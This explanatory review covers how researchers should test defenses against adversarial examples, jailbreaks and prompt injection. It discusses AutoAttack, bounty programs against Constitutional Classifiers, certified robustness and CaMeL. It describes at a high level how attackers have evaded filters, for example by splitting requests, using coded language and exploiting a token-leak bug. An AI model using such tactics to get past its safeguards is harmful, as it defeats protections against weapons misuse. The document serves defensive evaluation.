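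MELON stopped 24% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it and 5% when the attacker knew everything, so most of its small remaining protection came from secrecy. Attacks usually succeeded even with the design hidden, because the attacker could learn much of what was in the paper through repeated queries. These figures come from one model, and other systems may leak less. They also don't show how well MELON would work if it chose a different neutral task each time, which would make its secret more like a key.

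### Real attackers or the worst case?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on adversarial examples used rules that matched no real threat. In more than fifty papers, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can visibly crop the picture, because the viewers also want the stream to escape detection.

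They also showed that a network can resist attacks under one threat model and fail under another. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network on handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken under its own threat model, which limited how much each pixel could change. Gilmer and colleagues dropped that limit and required only that people could still read the digit. Changing the background then reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another attack drew a random straight line across the picture. It didn't use the network's weights or training data, and typically needed only six queries to cause an error.

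The opposing view is that an evaluation should measure the defense, not a particular attacker's circumstances. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that full access allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power for a similar reason. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes are a poor model of real threats, but expect a classifier that can't withstand them to fail under more realistic conditions too.

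Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are addressing different parts of the threat model. Gilmer and colleagues object mainly to unrealistic goals and overly tight limits on what the attacker can change, while their opponents are mostly concerned with the attacker's knowledge and computing power. A study can satisfy both sides by choosing a goal that real attackers have, allowing the methods those attackers would use, and giving them full knowledge of the defense. Goodfellow co-wrote both the paper by Gilmer and colleagues and the one by Carlini and colleagues.

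Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers state whether they aim to warn about a danger in a real product or to advance scientific understanding. For a warning, showing a harmful attack can be enough, even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend a narrow problem with formal rules, however artificial. It is a mistake to test under artificial rules and then claim to have made a product secure.

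### When limited access is a fair assumption

The two views do conflict over systems that attackers can't freely examine. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban people the first time they upload a prohibited picture. It may then be unrealistic to assume that attackers know the detector's weights or can practice on it thousands of times.

Such a claim is legitimate if the defender can enforce the limit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count queries, hide the filter's scores and store a secret key. Someone who downloads the model faces none of these restrictions, so the same claim would be false for a published copy.

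The claim also has to cover everything an attacker can do within the limit, including opening more accounts. Suppose each upload has a 1% chance of getting past the detector and every failure leads to a ban. A person with one account succeeds 1% of the time, but a person with 100 accounts succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

if the tries are independent. The relevant limit is then the cost of an account.

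Attackers can also practice on other models, either by training a substitute, as in Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge test, or by developing an attack on another company's model. Jain and colleagues found that a message that works on one model sometimes works unchanged on another. A test of a rate limit should therefore let the attacker prepare offline with full knowledge of the design, and count only the queries made after that.

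Finally, the designers should also report the ASR without the restriction, to show how much the defense depends on it. If the rate rises from 2% to 10%, a leak would be serious but manageable. If it rises to 95%, the defense depends almost entirely on the restriction. Athalye and colleagues mention a possible example, a defense that rebuilds pictures from patches of clean photographs. Its designers told them that it might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know the exact process. That may be true, but it is a separate claim and needs its own test.

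### Who moves last

The order of moves can matter as much as the attacker's knowledge. If the attacker has to commit first, the attack produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect examples and train on them. Tuning a defense to known attacks is then not a weakness, because the attacker cannot respond with a new one. Most work on adversarial examples assumes instead that the defender commits first.

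*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies a case in which the attacker goes first. Fawkes and LowKey are tools that slightly alter people's photographs before they post them online. The changes are meant to make a company's facial recognition system, once trained on those photographs, fail to recognize the same people in unaltered pictures. In data poisoning terms, the person posting the photographs is the attacker and the company is the defender, although the company is the one invading someone's privacy.

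The tools worked against an ordinary recognition model, which misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. But the tools were public, so a company could run them on other photographs and train a model to match the altered and unaltered versions of a face. The error rate for protected people then fell to that of the average person. A detector trained in a similar way found altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall.

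A company didn't have to know about the tools, because it could keep the old photographs and wait for better models. Version 1.0 of Fawkes made the model it targeted fail every time, but did little against two newer ones. Updating the tool didn't protect earlier photographs either. When half of a person's pictures were protected with the original version and half with version 1.0, the targeted model was wrong only 6% of the time.

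Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race here, because nobody can alter a photograph after a company has copied it. They used curated collections of celebrity faces with one protected person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on those details. A tool that made a secret random choice for each user might stop a company from learning how it alters pictures, but designing one was an open problem, and it would still have to fool every future model.

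When a company runs a filter on its own server, attackers can adapt to the filter, but the company can then update it and force them to adapt again. Updates limit how long an attack remains useful, but they don't recover a file that an agent has already sent to a thief. If the company publishes the filter's weights, it loses much of this advantage, because attackers can keep developing attacks against the old copy and anyone who hasn't updated remains exposed.

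Backdoors have features of both cases. A backdoor in published weights resembles an altered photograph, because it has to survive every detector anyone invents later. This helps the defender only if someone checks old models with detectors the attacker couldn't test against in advance.

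## How should the authors of a defense test it?

After writing a threat model, researchers have to try to break their own defense. If an attack fails, the cause could be a strong defense or a weak attack, and most advice on testing is about how to tell which.

Much of that advice comes from three papers. Athalye and colleagues listed signs that a defense is masking its gradients. A year later, Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist based on mistakes in earlier evaluations, with items ranging from the threat model to the release of code. Nasr and colleagues updated the advice for language models, adding human attackers and automated attacks with large computing budgets.

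### A working procedure

Put together, their recommendations come to roughly this:

1. Write down the threat model, stop changing the defense, and release the code and the trained model used in the test.
2. Run the attack on a similar model without the defense. If it fails there, fix the attack first.
3. Work out why existing attacks fail against the defense, and change them to suit. The attack should cover the whole system, including any filter or detector.
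4. Switch off parts of the defense. If it makes random choices, fix them to one value, check that the attack now succeeds, and then bring the randomness back gradually.
5. Add attacks that work in different ways, such as one that uses no gradients and one computed on a similar model. Two nearly identical attacks add little.
6. Give each attack enough steps or queries that more would not help.
7. Run the checks in the next part, and repair any attack that fails one.
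8. Report the accuracy on clean inputs, the result of the worst attack on each input, and every setting used.

The third step takes the most thought. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed where the defense might be weak, wrote a better loss function, and used what they learned from each attempt in the next. A checklist can't replace this work, and Carlini and colleagues warn that following theirs blindly "will likely be counterproductive". They expect some useless defenses would satisfy every item, while adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known at the time, did not satisfy them all.

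New attacks need testing too, since it is easy to write one that would fail against any model. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a new attack on defenses that others have already broken, or on a model made weak on purpose.

### Five checks for a broken attack

Most of the checks compare two attackers, one of whom can do everything the other can and more. The better-equipped attacker can ignore the extra options, so they should never do worse. If they do, something is wrong with the attack.

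An attack that takes many steps should beat a single-step attack. If it doesn't, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum where the loss is too low to fool the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the loss at each step for a single image and trying a smaller step size.

White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, because an attacker who has the gradients can still choose to use only queries. If a black-box attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Comparing the attacks image by image helps, because a gradient attack can succeed more often overall and still fail on images where the black-box attack succeeds. Those images are a good place to look for the fault.

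Random search should not succeed where a gradient attack fails. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing at least 100,000 random points within the allowed distance of an image. If the model misclassifies any of them after a gradient attack on that image has failed, the gradient attack needs to be improved.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the allowed change. Accuracy should fall steadily to the level of guessing, because with no limit every attack should succeed, if only by turning the picture into one from another class. Even with a limit, some robustness claims are impossible. On MNIST, the median Euclidean distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no classifier can be robust to much larger changes on most digits. The plot exposes errors like Sabre's 92.66% accuracy when the allowed change was large enough to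 turn every picture solid gray.

The last check is that adding steps or queries eventually stops raising the attack's success rate. If doubling the number of steps still raises it, the attack needs to run longer. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually need 100 to 1,000 steps, and black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a designer has little reason to stop early.

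These checks can reveal a weak attack, but an attack that passes them may still be weak. For example, a randomized defense may cause both gradient and black-box attacks to fail, and both will then give similar estimates of robust accuracy that are far too high.

### Scoring each input by its worst attack

Suppose a designer runs three attacks on 100 pictures that the model normally gets right. Each attack fools the model on a different 20 pictures, so the model's robust accuracy against any single attack is 80%. An attacker with access to the model can try all three on each picture and keep whichever works, so the model stays correct on only 40 pictures.

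Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model is still correct after attack a on picture x, and 0 otherwise. The two ways of scoring n pictures are

worst single attack: minₐ (1/n) Σₓ c(a, x) = 80%,

worst attack on each picture: (1/n) Σₓ minₐ c(a, x) = 40%.

Only the second formula matches the definition of robust accuracy, which counts a picture as a failure if any one change fools the model. If all three attacks had fooled the model on the same 20 pictures, both formulas would give 80%, so a reader can't tell from the separate totals whether the attacks succeeded on the same pictures.

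Real attacks overlap much more than in this example. One CIFAR-10 network kept 69.6%, 66.8%, 29.7% and 29.1% accuracy under four attacks. The correct method, which counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks, gave 26.9%, only about 2 points below the result for the strongest attack alone. Averaging the four results is a worse mistake and would have given 49%.

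### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Those four attacks make up AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without any tuning (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, and attributed these errors to the need to adjust attack settings for every new defense.

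The last column of the table shows how badly each attack can fail on its own. It gives the largest gap, across the deterministic models they tested, between a model's accuracy under that attack and its accuracy under the best of the four.

| Attack | How it works | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with the standard loss | Follows the gradient, halving its step size when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far | 89 points |
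| Auto-PGD with a new loss | Does the same, aiming at nine wrong labels in turn | 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the label | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Searches at random, using only the model's output scores | 70 points |

The new loss, in its basic form, is

−(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the true label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If a defense multiplies every logit by 100, the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally and the loss stays the same. The oversized logits that protected defensive distillation from earlier attacks therefore make no difference. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the standard loss, but 41.2% with the new one.

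Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 that make no random choices, 48 were less robust than reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and 8 by more than 30. The remaining model's result differed from the reported figure by only 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack that needed much more computation. AutoAttack was not adapted to any of these defenses, which means that many of the original evaluations had missed weaknesses that a well-tuned general attack could find.

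The public leaderboard RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack as its standard test and had more than 120 evaluations by 2021. It excludes defenses whose gradients are generally zero, that make random choices, or that run an optimization loop while classifying. These three types of defense correspond closely to the three kinds of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had described. Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that was reliable against them, so designers of such defenses have to build their own attacks.

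The leaderboard also automates one of the five checks. It displays a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. The idea came from a version of k-Winners-Take-All with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.5%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.4%.

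### Why a standard suite is only a minimum

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. It is quite accurate for adversarially trained models, which it suits best. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries shown in the RobustBench paper, all adversarially trained, the best known attack was at most 0.06 points better than AutoAttack.

Elsewhere it leaves more room for error. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to assemble suites from existing attacks. The new suites measured lower accuracy than the best previous evaluation on 29 of 45 top RobustBench defenses, without any tuning to the defense. Once a suite is public, however, it is also a fixed attack distribution, and DUCAT's dummy labels were enough to mislead AutoAttack.

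*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that the benchmark is unrealistically strong. At the leaderboard's usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, simple detectors recognize AutoAttack's images almost perfectly, and other attacks do better against a model that has such a detector. The detection rate is not evidence that a defense is secure, though, because AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors.

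### Watching the attack run

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned several of the checks into a program that monitors a gradient attack and reports what went wrong.

| What the program detects | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | The defense contains a step with no useful derivative | Replace that step on the backward pass (BPDA) |
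| The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points right next to the picture | The gradient is mostly noise | Average over many gradients (EOT) |
| The attack found a working example, then moved on and returned a failure | A bug in the attack code | Keep the best example found |
| At least 1% of the total progress came in the last 10 steps | The attack stopped too early | Take more or larger steps |
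| The example fools a stand-in model but not the real defense | The attack leaves out part of the defense | Attack the whole system |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | The attack is stuck in a flat region | Change the loss |

Four popular attack libraries supplied versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that contained the third fault, so a designer could introduce it without writing any faulty code.

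Pintor and colleagues tried the program on seven defenses whose evaluations were already known to be wrong, and it raised at least one alarm for each. After the remedies, accuracy on 100 test pictures fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. The program raised no alarms for the two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. The last two remedies still require a person to design a new loss, and knowing how others had broken these defenses presumably helped.

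The comparison with Auto-PGD is another reason not to rely on standard attacks. Against a defense that compresses images as JPEG files, the stronger of the two Auto-PGD versions left 51% accuracy, while an attack that accounted for the compression left 1%.

The program also raised an alarm for six newer models, five of them from RobustBench, because attacks with no limit failed on 2 to 10 of the 10 pictures tested. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. The alarm is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't measure how much lower the true accuracy is.

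### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test of the attack itself. It compares a defense paper to a mathematical proof. A critic can reject a proof by pointing to a bad line, but has usually had to build a working attack to reject a defense. The test lets a critic show that the evaluation is faulty without first breaking the defense.

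It changes the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the original attack finds one:

1. Take a clean picture and sample random points around it, some well inside the limit ε and some exactly at the limit.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, one for the clean picture and the inner points, and the other for the points at the limit. Skip the picture if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
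4. Run the designers' original attack on the new model. Every point at the limit is now a valid adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
5. Repeat for many pictures. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them and does much better than random guessing with a similar number of tries.

For a defense with a detector, the planted examples must also escape detection. In a second version of the test, they must instead be ones that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

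The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defenses failed a test of whether the attack could find a planted example. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because part of the network kept changing during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 increased that rate to 100% and reduced the defense's accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%. For the other, the original attack had ignored the detector. An attack that targeted the detector found the planted example 99% of the time and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

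The two faulty evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the designers gave a sound attack the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so on images the model already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. The test's difficulty needs adjusting for each defense, and a test that is too hard can fail an adequate attack.

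### How far the rules spread

Pintor and colleagues wrote that researchers had "mostly neglected" the guidelines because they were hard to apply. AutoAttack was much easier to adopt. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a 2026 privacy paper, cites the 2019 checklist and runs AutoAttack on 1,024 pictures, describing the suite as a response to the checklist's advice. AutoAttack provides varied attacks and adjusts its own step sizes, but it can't provide an attack designed for a particular defense, which is the most important part of an evaluation according to the checklist.

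In 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that adaptive evaluation for language models was "strictly *worse*" than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. Even authors who went beyond fixed lists of prompts usually ran a general attack such as GCG unchanged.

### What changes for text

Some of the checks work differently for text. If a black-box attack beats a gradient attack on an image classifier, the designer should suspect gradient masking. The same result is normal on a language model, because gradients are less useful there. Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe gradient-based optimization on language models as close to random search in the 2026 version of their paper, now titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. A failed gradient attack is therefore very weak evidence that a text defense works.

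The check that allows unlimited changes has no direct equivalent either, since most text attackers can already write anything. A designer can instead weaken the defense, for example by raising a filter's alarm threshold until it blocks nothing, and confirm that the attack success rate (ASR) returns to its undefended level. The check on the number of steps carries over easily. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, the ASR was still rising after 15 rounds, so by this check the attackers needed more tries.

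Planting a weakness also works for text. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) investigated why the text attacks of the time mostly failed against chatbots. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, a small early language model, produce a very unlikely word, then tested whether two leading attacks could find any input with the same effect. The attacks succeeded in 11.1% and 3.1% of cases, and in only 30.6% and 9.5% when given ten times as much text to work with. Their failure against chatbots was therefore weak evidence that the chatbots were robust. The researchers also used ordinary image attacks on models that accept pictures as well as text, and these succeeded every time. Text attacks have improved since, but the same test would still be useful for a new one.

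Scoring adds another source of error. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defense filters answers with a model similar to the one that scores them, both may miss the same harmful answers, which would make the defense look nearly perfect.

Other people are also less likely to catch mistakes in text defenses. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that these defenses will get fewer independent re-evaluations than image defenses did, because attacks on large models are slow and expensive. Nasr and colleagues advise authors to spend time attacking their own defense by hand, since they know it best, and to give other people a simple way to try. They want companies to tell their human testers exactly which defenses are in place. They also warn designers not to treat their own search and reinforcement-learning attacks as a target,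 because those attacks would then become one more fixed set to tune against.

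## What evidence should convince a reader that a defense is robust?

Even a careful test can't prove that a defense is robust. It can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. How strongly that failure supports the defense depends on who tried to break it and how. The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest and gives the most that each can show if nobody made a mistake.

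| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Few successes on a static benchmark | Known attacks of these kinds rarely work |
| Few successes by a general attack program, run unchanged | This program rarely succeeds within this budget |
| A failed adaptive attack by the designers | People who knew the defense well tried the listed methods and failed |
| Failed adaptive attacks by outsiders working for a reward | These people failed, given this access, time and incentive |
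| Restrictions built into the surrounding software | Untrusted text can't cause the listed actions, if the software is correct |
| A mathematical proof | No attack in the stated set can succeed on this input, whatever the attacker knows |

The ranking reflects how much each kind of evidence rules out among the attacks it covers, which may not be the attacks a user faces. For example, a proof that a defense withstands tiny changes to a picture is of little use to a company whose attackers write emails.

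### What a run of failed attacks shows

If each independent trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 failed trials in a row, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the trials came from. If a tester picks 300 attacks at random from a public list, the result applies only to that list, and an adaptive attacker doesn't pick at random from any list. If the tester rewords one trick 300 times, the trials aren't independent, and the result is almost no evidence about other tricks.

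Pooling trials across scenarios can also hide a weakness in one of them. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran between language models, attackers failed in all 315 first rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, which puts their average success rate below about 1%. But each of the 21 scenarios had only 15 contests, and 15 failures put the upper bound on the attackers' success rate in any single scenario at 18%. In one scenario, the password task, Opus lost most of its contests once the attackers had 15 rounds.

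### How success grows with the attacker's budget

As with the attacker who opened 100 accounts, a success rate of 1% per try becomes about 63% over 100 independent tries. Whether real attacks add up this way depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If pᵢ is the chance of success per try on task i, and there are m tasks, the share of tasks broken within k tries is

ASR(k) = (1/m) Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ].

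Suppose two defenses are each tested on 100 tasks. With the first, an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, whatever the task. With the second, attacks always succeed on one task and never on the other 99. Both defenses have an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% on the first try, but after 100 tries per task, the first has an ASR of about 63% and the second still has 1%. The first is much harder to fix because every task is vulnerable, while the second needs a fix for only one task. A reader can't tell from a single ASR which case applies.

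A curve of attack success rate (ASR) against the number of tries is convincing evidence, and it lets readers look up the ASR at the budget they expect their own attackers to have. Cisco compared 15 models under single-message attacks and attacks spread over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar ASRs under single-message attacks, at 2.19% and 2.74%, but reached 11.16% and 24.68% under multi-turn attacks. Three Amazon models had lower ASRs under multi-turn attacks, so a longer conversation isn't simply a larger number of tries.

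A flat curve may mean only that the attack stopped improving while weaknesses remained. Nasr and colleagues' search attack usually leveled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, but results varied a lot between runs. A real attacker can also practice in private and use only the attempt that worked. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues describe their success rates at fooling commercial models with altered pictures as lower bounds.

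### Paying people to break the defense

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have one of the best-documented records against outside attackers. These filters are meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers write rules for permitted and forbidden content, have a language model generate examples from them, and train the filters on those examples. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker who needs a new trick for every question is less dangerous.

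Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on ten such questions, and told participants how the system was built. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, but the program paid $95,000 for partial successes.

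This is strong evidence about an impractical system, since the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The paper's other well-known result, a rise of only 0.38 percentage points in refusals, comes from a later version with different rules. That version blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the participants never attacked it. Sharma and colleagues therefore didn't show that a single system could both withstand the participants' attacks and keep refusals low.

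The successful participants mostly exploited the grading. They reworded questions to sound harmless, or produced very long answers that scored points through length. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after a filter was triggered. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count it against the filters, but it should count in judging whether the whole system is robust, because a real attacker would have used the error too.

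In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of its Constitutional Classifiers defense that covered chemical weapons online for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post on the results, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one, and they shared $55,000. The demonstration would have looked like a success if it had ended on the fifth day.

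The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in practice it could update them or investigate users who kept setting them off.

Later versions did better. Attackers had learned to split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in coded language that a filter reading only the output couldn't interpret. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a filter that reads the question and the answer together. To save computation, the final version first checks every exchange with a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter.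 A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. A universal jailbreak had to get all eight answered.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
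| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the system in the last row as the most robust of the four, after 1,736 hours of attacks. Too few vulnerabilities were found to be sure. If the first and last systems had the same underlying rate, the last would still have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. Even that figure assumes that attempts are independent, although people often send many versions of one idea. The 95% interval for the last system's rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the rate of the oldest system.

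The zero in the third row covers only the bounty program. According to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. If nobody breaks a defense in a contest, that shows only that the participants failed with the time, access and rewards they had. Rewards matter because an attacker may value a jailbreak at more than the prize. Sharma and colleagues also point out that they paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail, so participants had no reason to look for a stronger attack.

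The number of participants matters as well as their skill. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, participants together beat all 29 scenarios used to compare them with the search attack, but only three individuals tried every one. The best succeeded in 75%, against 69% for the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison favors the group, because up to about 500 people could attempt a scenario while the search had one run. A defense can therefore survive a few capable testers and still fail against a few hundred. An attacker needs only one success, and in one challenge with the MELON defense, 0.4% of submissions succeeded.

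Failure to find a universal jailbreak does not show that a model has no jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that governments, outside companies and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its release in 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak. Within weeks, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Both reports can be true, since a jailbreak can work without being universal.

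### Proofs for pictures

A proof removes the need to guess how hard the attackers tried. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analyzed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It turns any classifier f into a more stable one:

1. Make many copies of the picture x and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
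2. Run f on the copies and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Using a fresh set of noisy copies, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability that f gives this label.
4. If p is greater than ½, certify that the answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here R is a Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If p is ½ or less, the system gives no answer.

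The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Even for the worst possible f, a change δ can't push the probability of the winning label below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ < R. The argument assumes nothing about f, so knowing its weights doesn't help an attacker, and gradient masking can't produce a false result.

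Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and f labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least 0.897. The certified radius is then 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63.

The certified radius is very small. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors has 150,528 values, so changing each value by ε moves the picture a distance of 388ε. The change that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon in 2014 had an ε of 0.007, or a distance of 2.7, which is more than four times the certified radius. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the pictures harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5.

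### Proofs against poisoned data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies a similar idea to training data. It splits the data into separate parts using a fixed rule, trains one network on each part, and has the networks vote. Each poisoned example an attacker adds affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 150 of 250 networks vote "cat" and 69 vote "dog", then 40 poisoned examples can at worst narrow the vote to 110 to 109, and "cat" still wins.

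The same count applies to a picture that contains a trigger, so the certificate also limits backdoors. It doesn't rule out a trigger that would have fooled the networks without any poisoning. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test pictures against nine added examples. Qi and colleagues planted backdoors in the same dataset with 150 mislabeled pictures, far more than the certificate covers. The method also doesn't help a customer who receives a finished model, because the attacker may never have split the data.

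Every certificate covers only what its proof assumes. A proof about Euclidean distance doesn't cover a rotated picture, and a proof about an algorithm doesn't cover a bug in the code that implements it. Rando and colleagues see little hope of comparable guarantees for language models, because researchers can't formally define either the harm or the set of allowed attacks.

Narrow guarantees exist for text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives one for attacks that add up to a fixed number of tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defense deletes tokens from the end one at a time and runs a filter on each shortened version. One of those versions is the original request, so if the filter catches the original, the defense also catches the request with tokens added. The proof doesn't cover rewording the request, which is what most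 people would try first.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Another approach accepts that a model will sometimes obey an injection and restricts what can follow. CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), does this for AI agents. Say a user asks an agent to send a report to a colleague whose address is in some meeting notes:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, extract the address, send the report.
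2. A second model, which can't take any actions, reads the notes and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeping a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks a security policy, such as "send a document only to people who already have access to it". If the action breaks the policy, the software stops or asks the user.

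An instruction in the notes to delete every file has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files. An attacker could still replace the colleague's address, because the program uses that part of the notes. The policy check is meant to catch this. The guarantee holds even if an injection completely fools the second model, so it doesn't depend on that model's training.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the quality of its policies, which someone has to write. A user who gets too many requests for approval may start approving everything. CaMeL also doesn't stop an injection from putting false statements into a summary, because doing so requires no forbidden action.

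With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee, but its size depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing such defenses on tasks where the untrusted text legitimately influences the agent's actions.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A defense that experts can break may still be worth having if breaking it takes long enough. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

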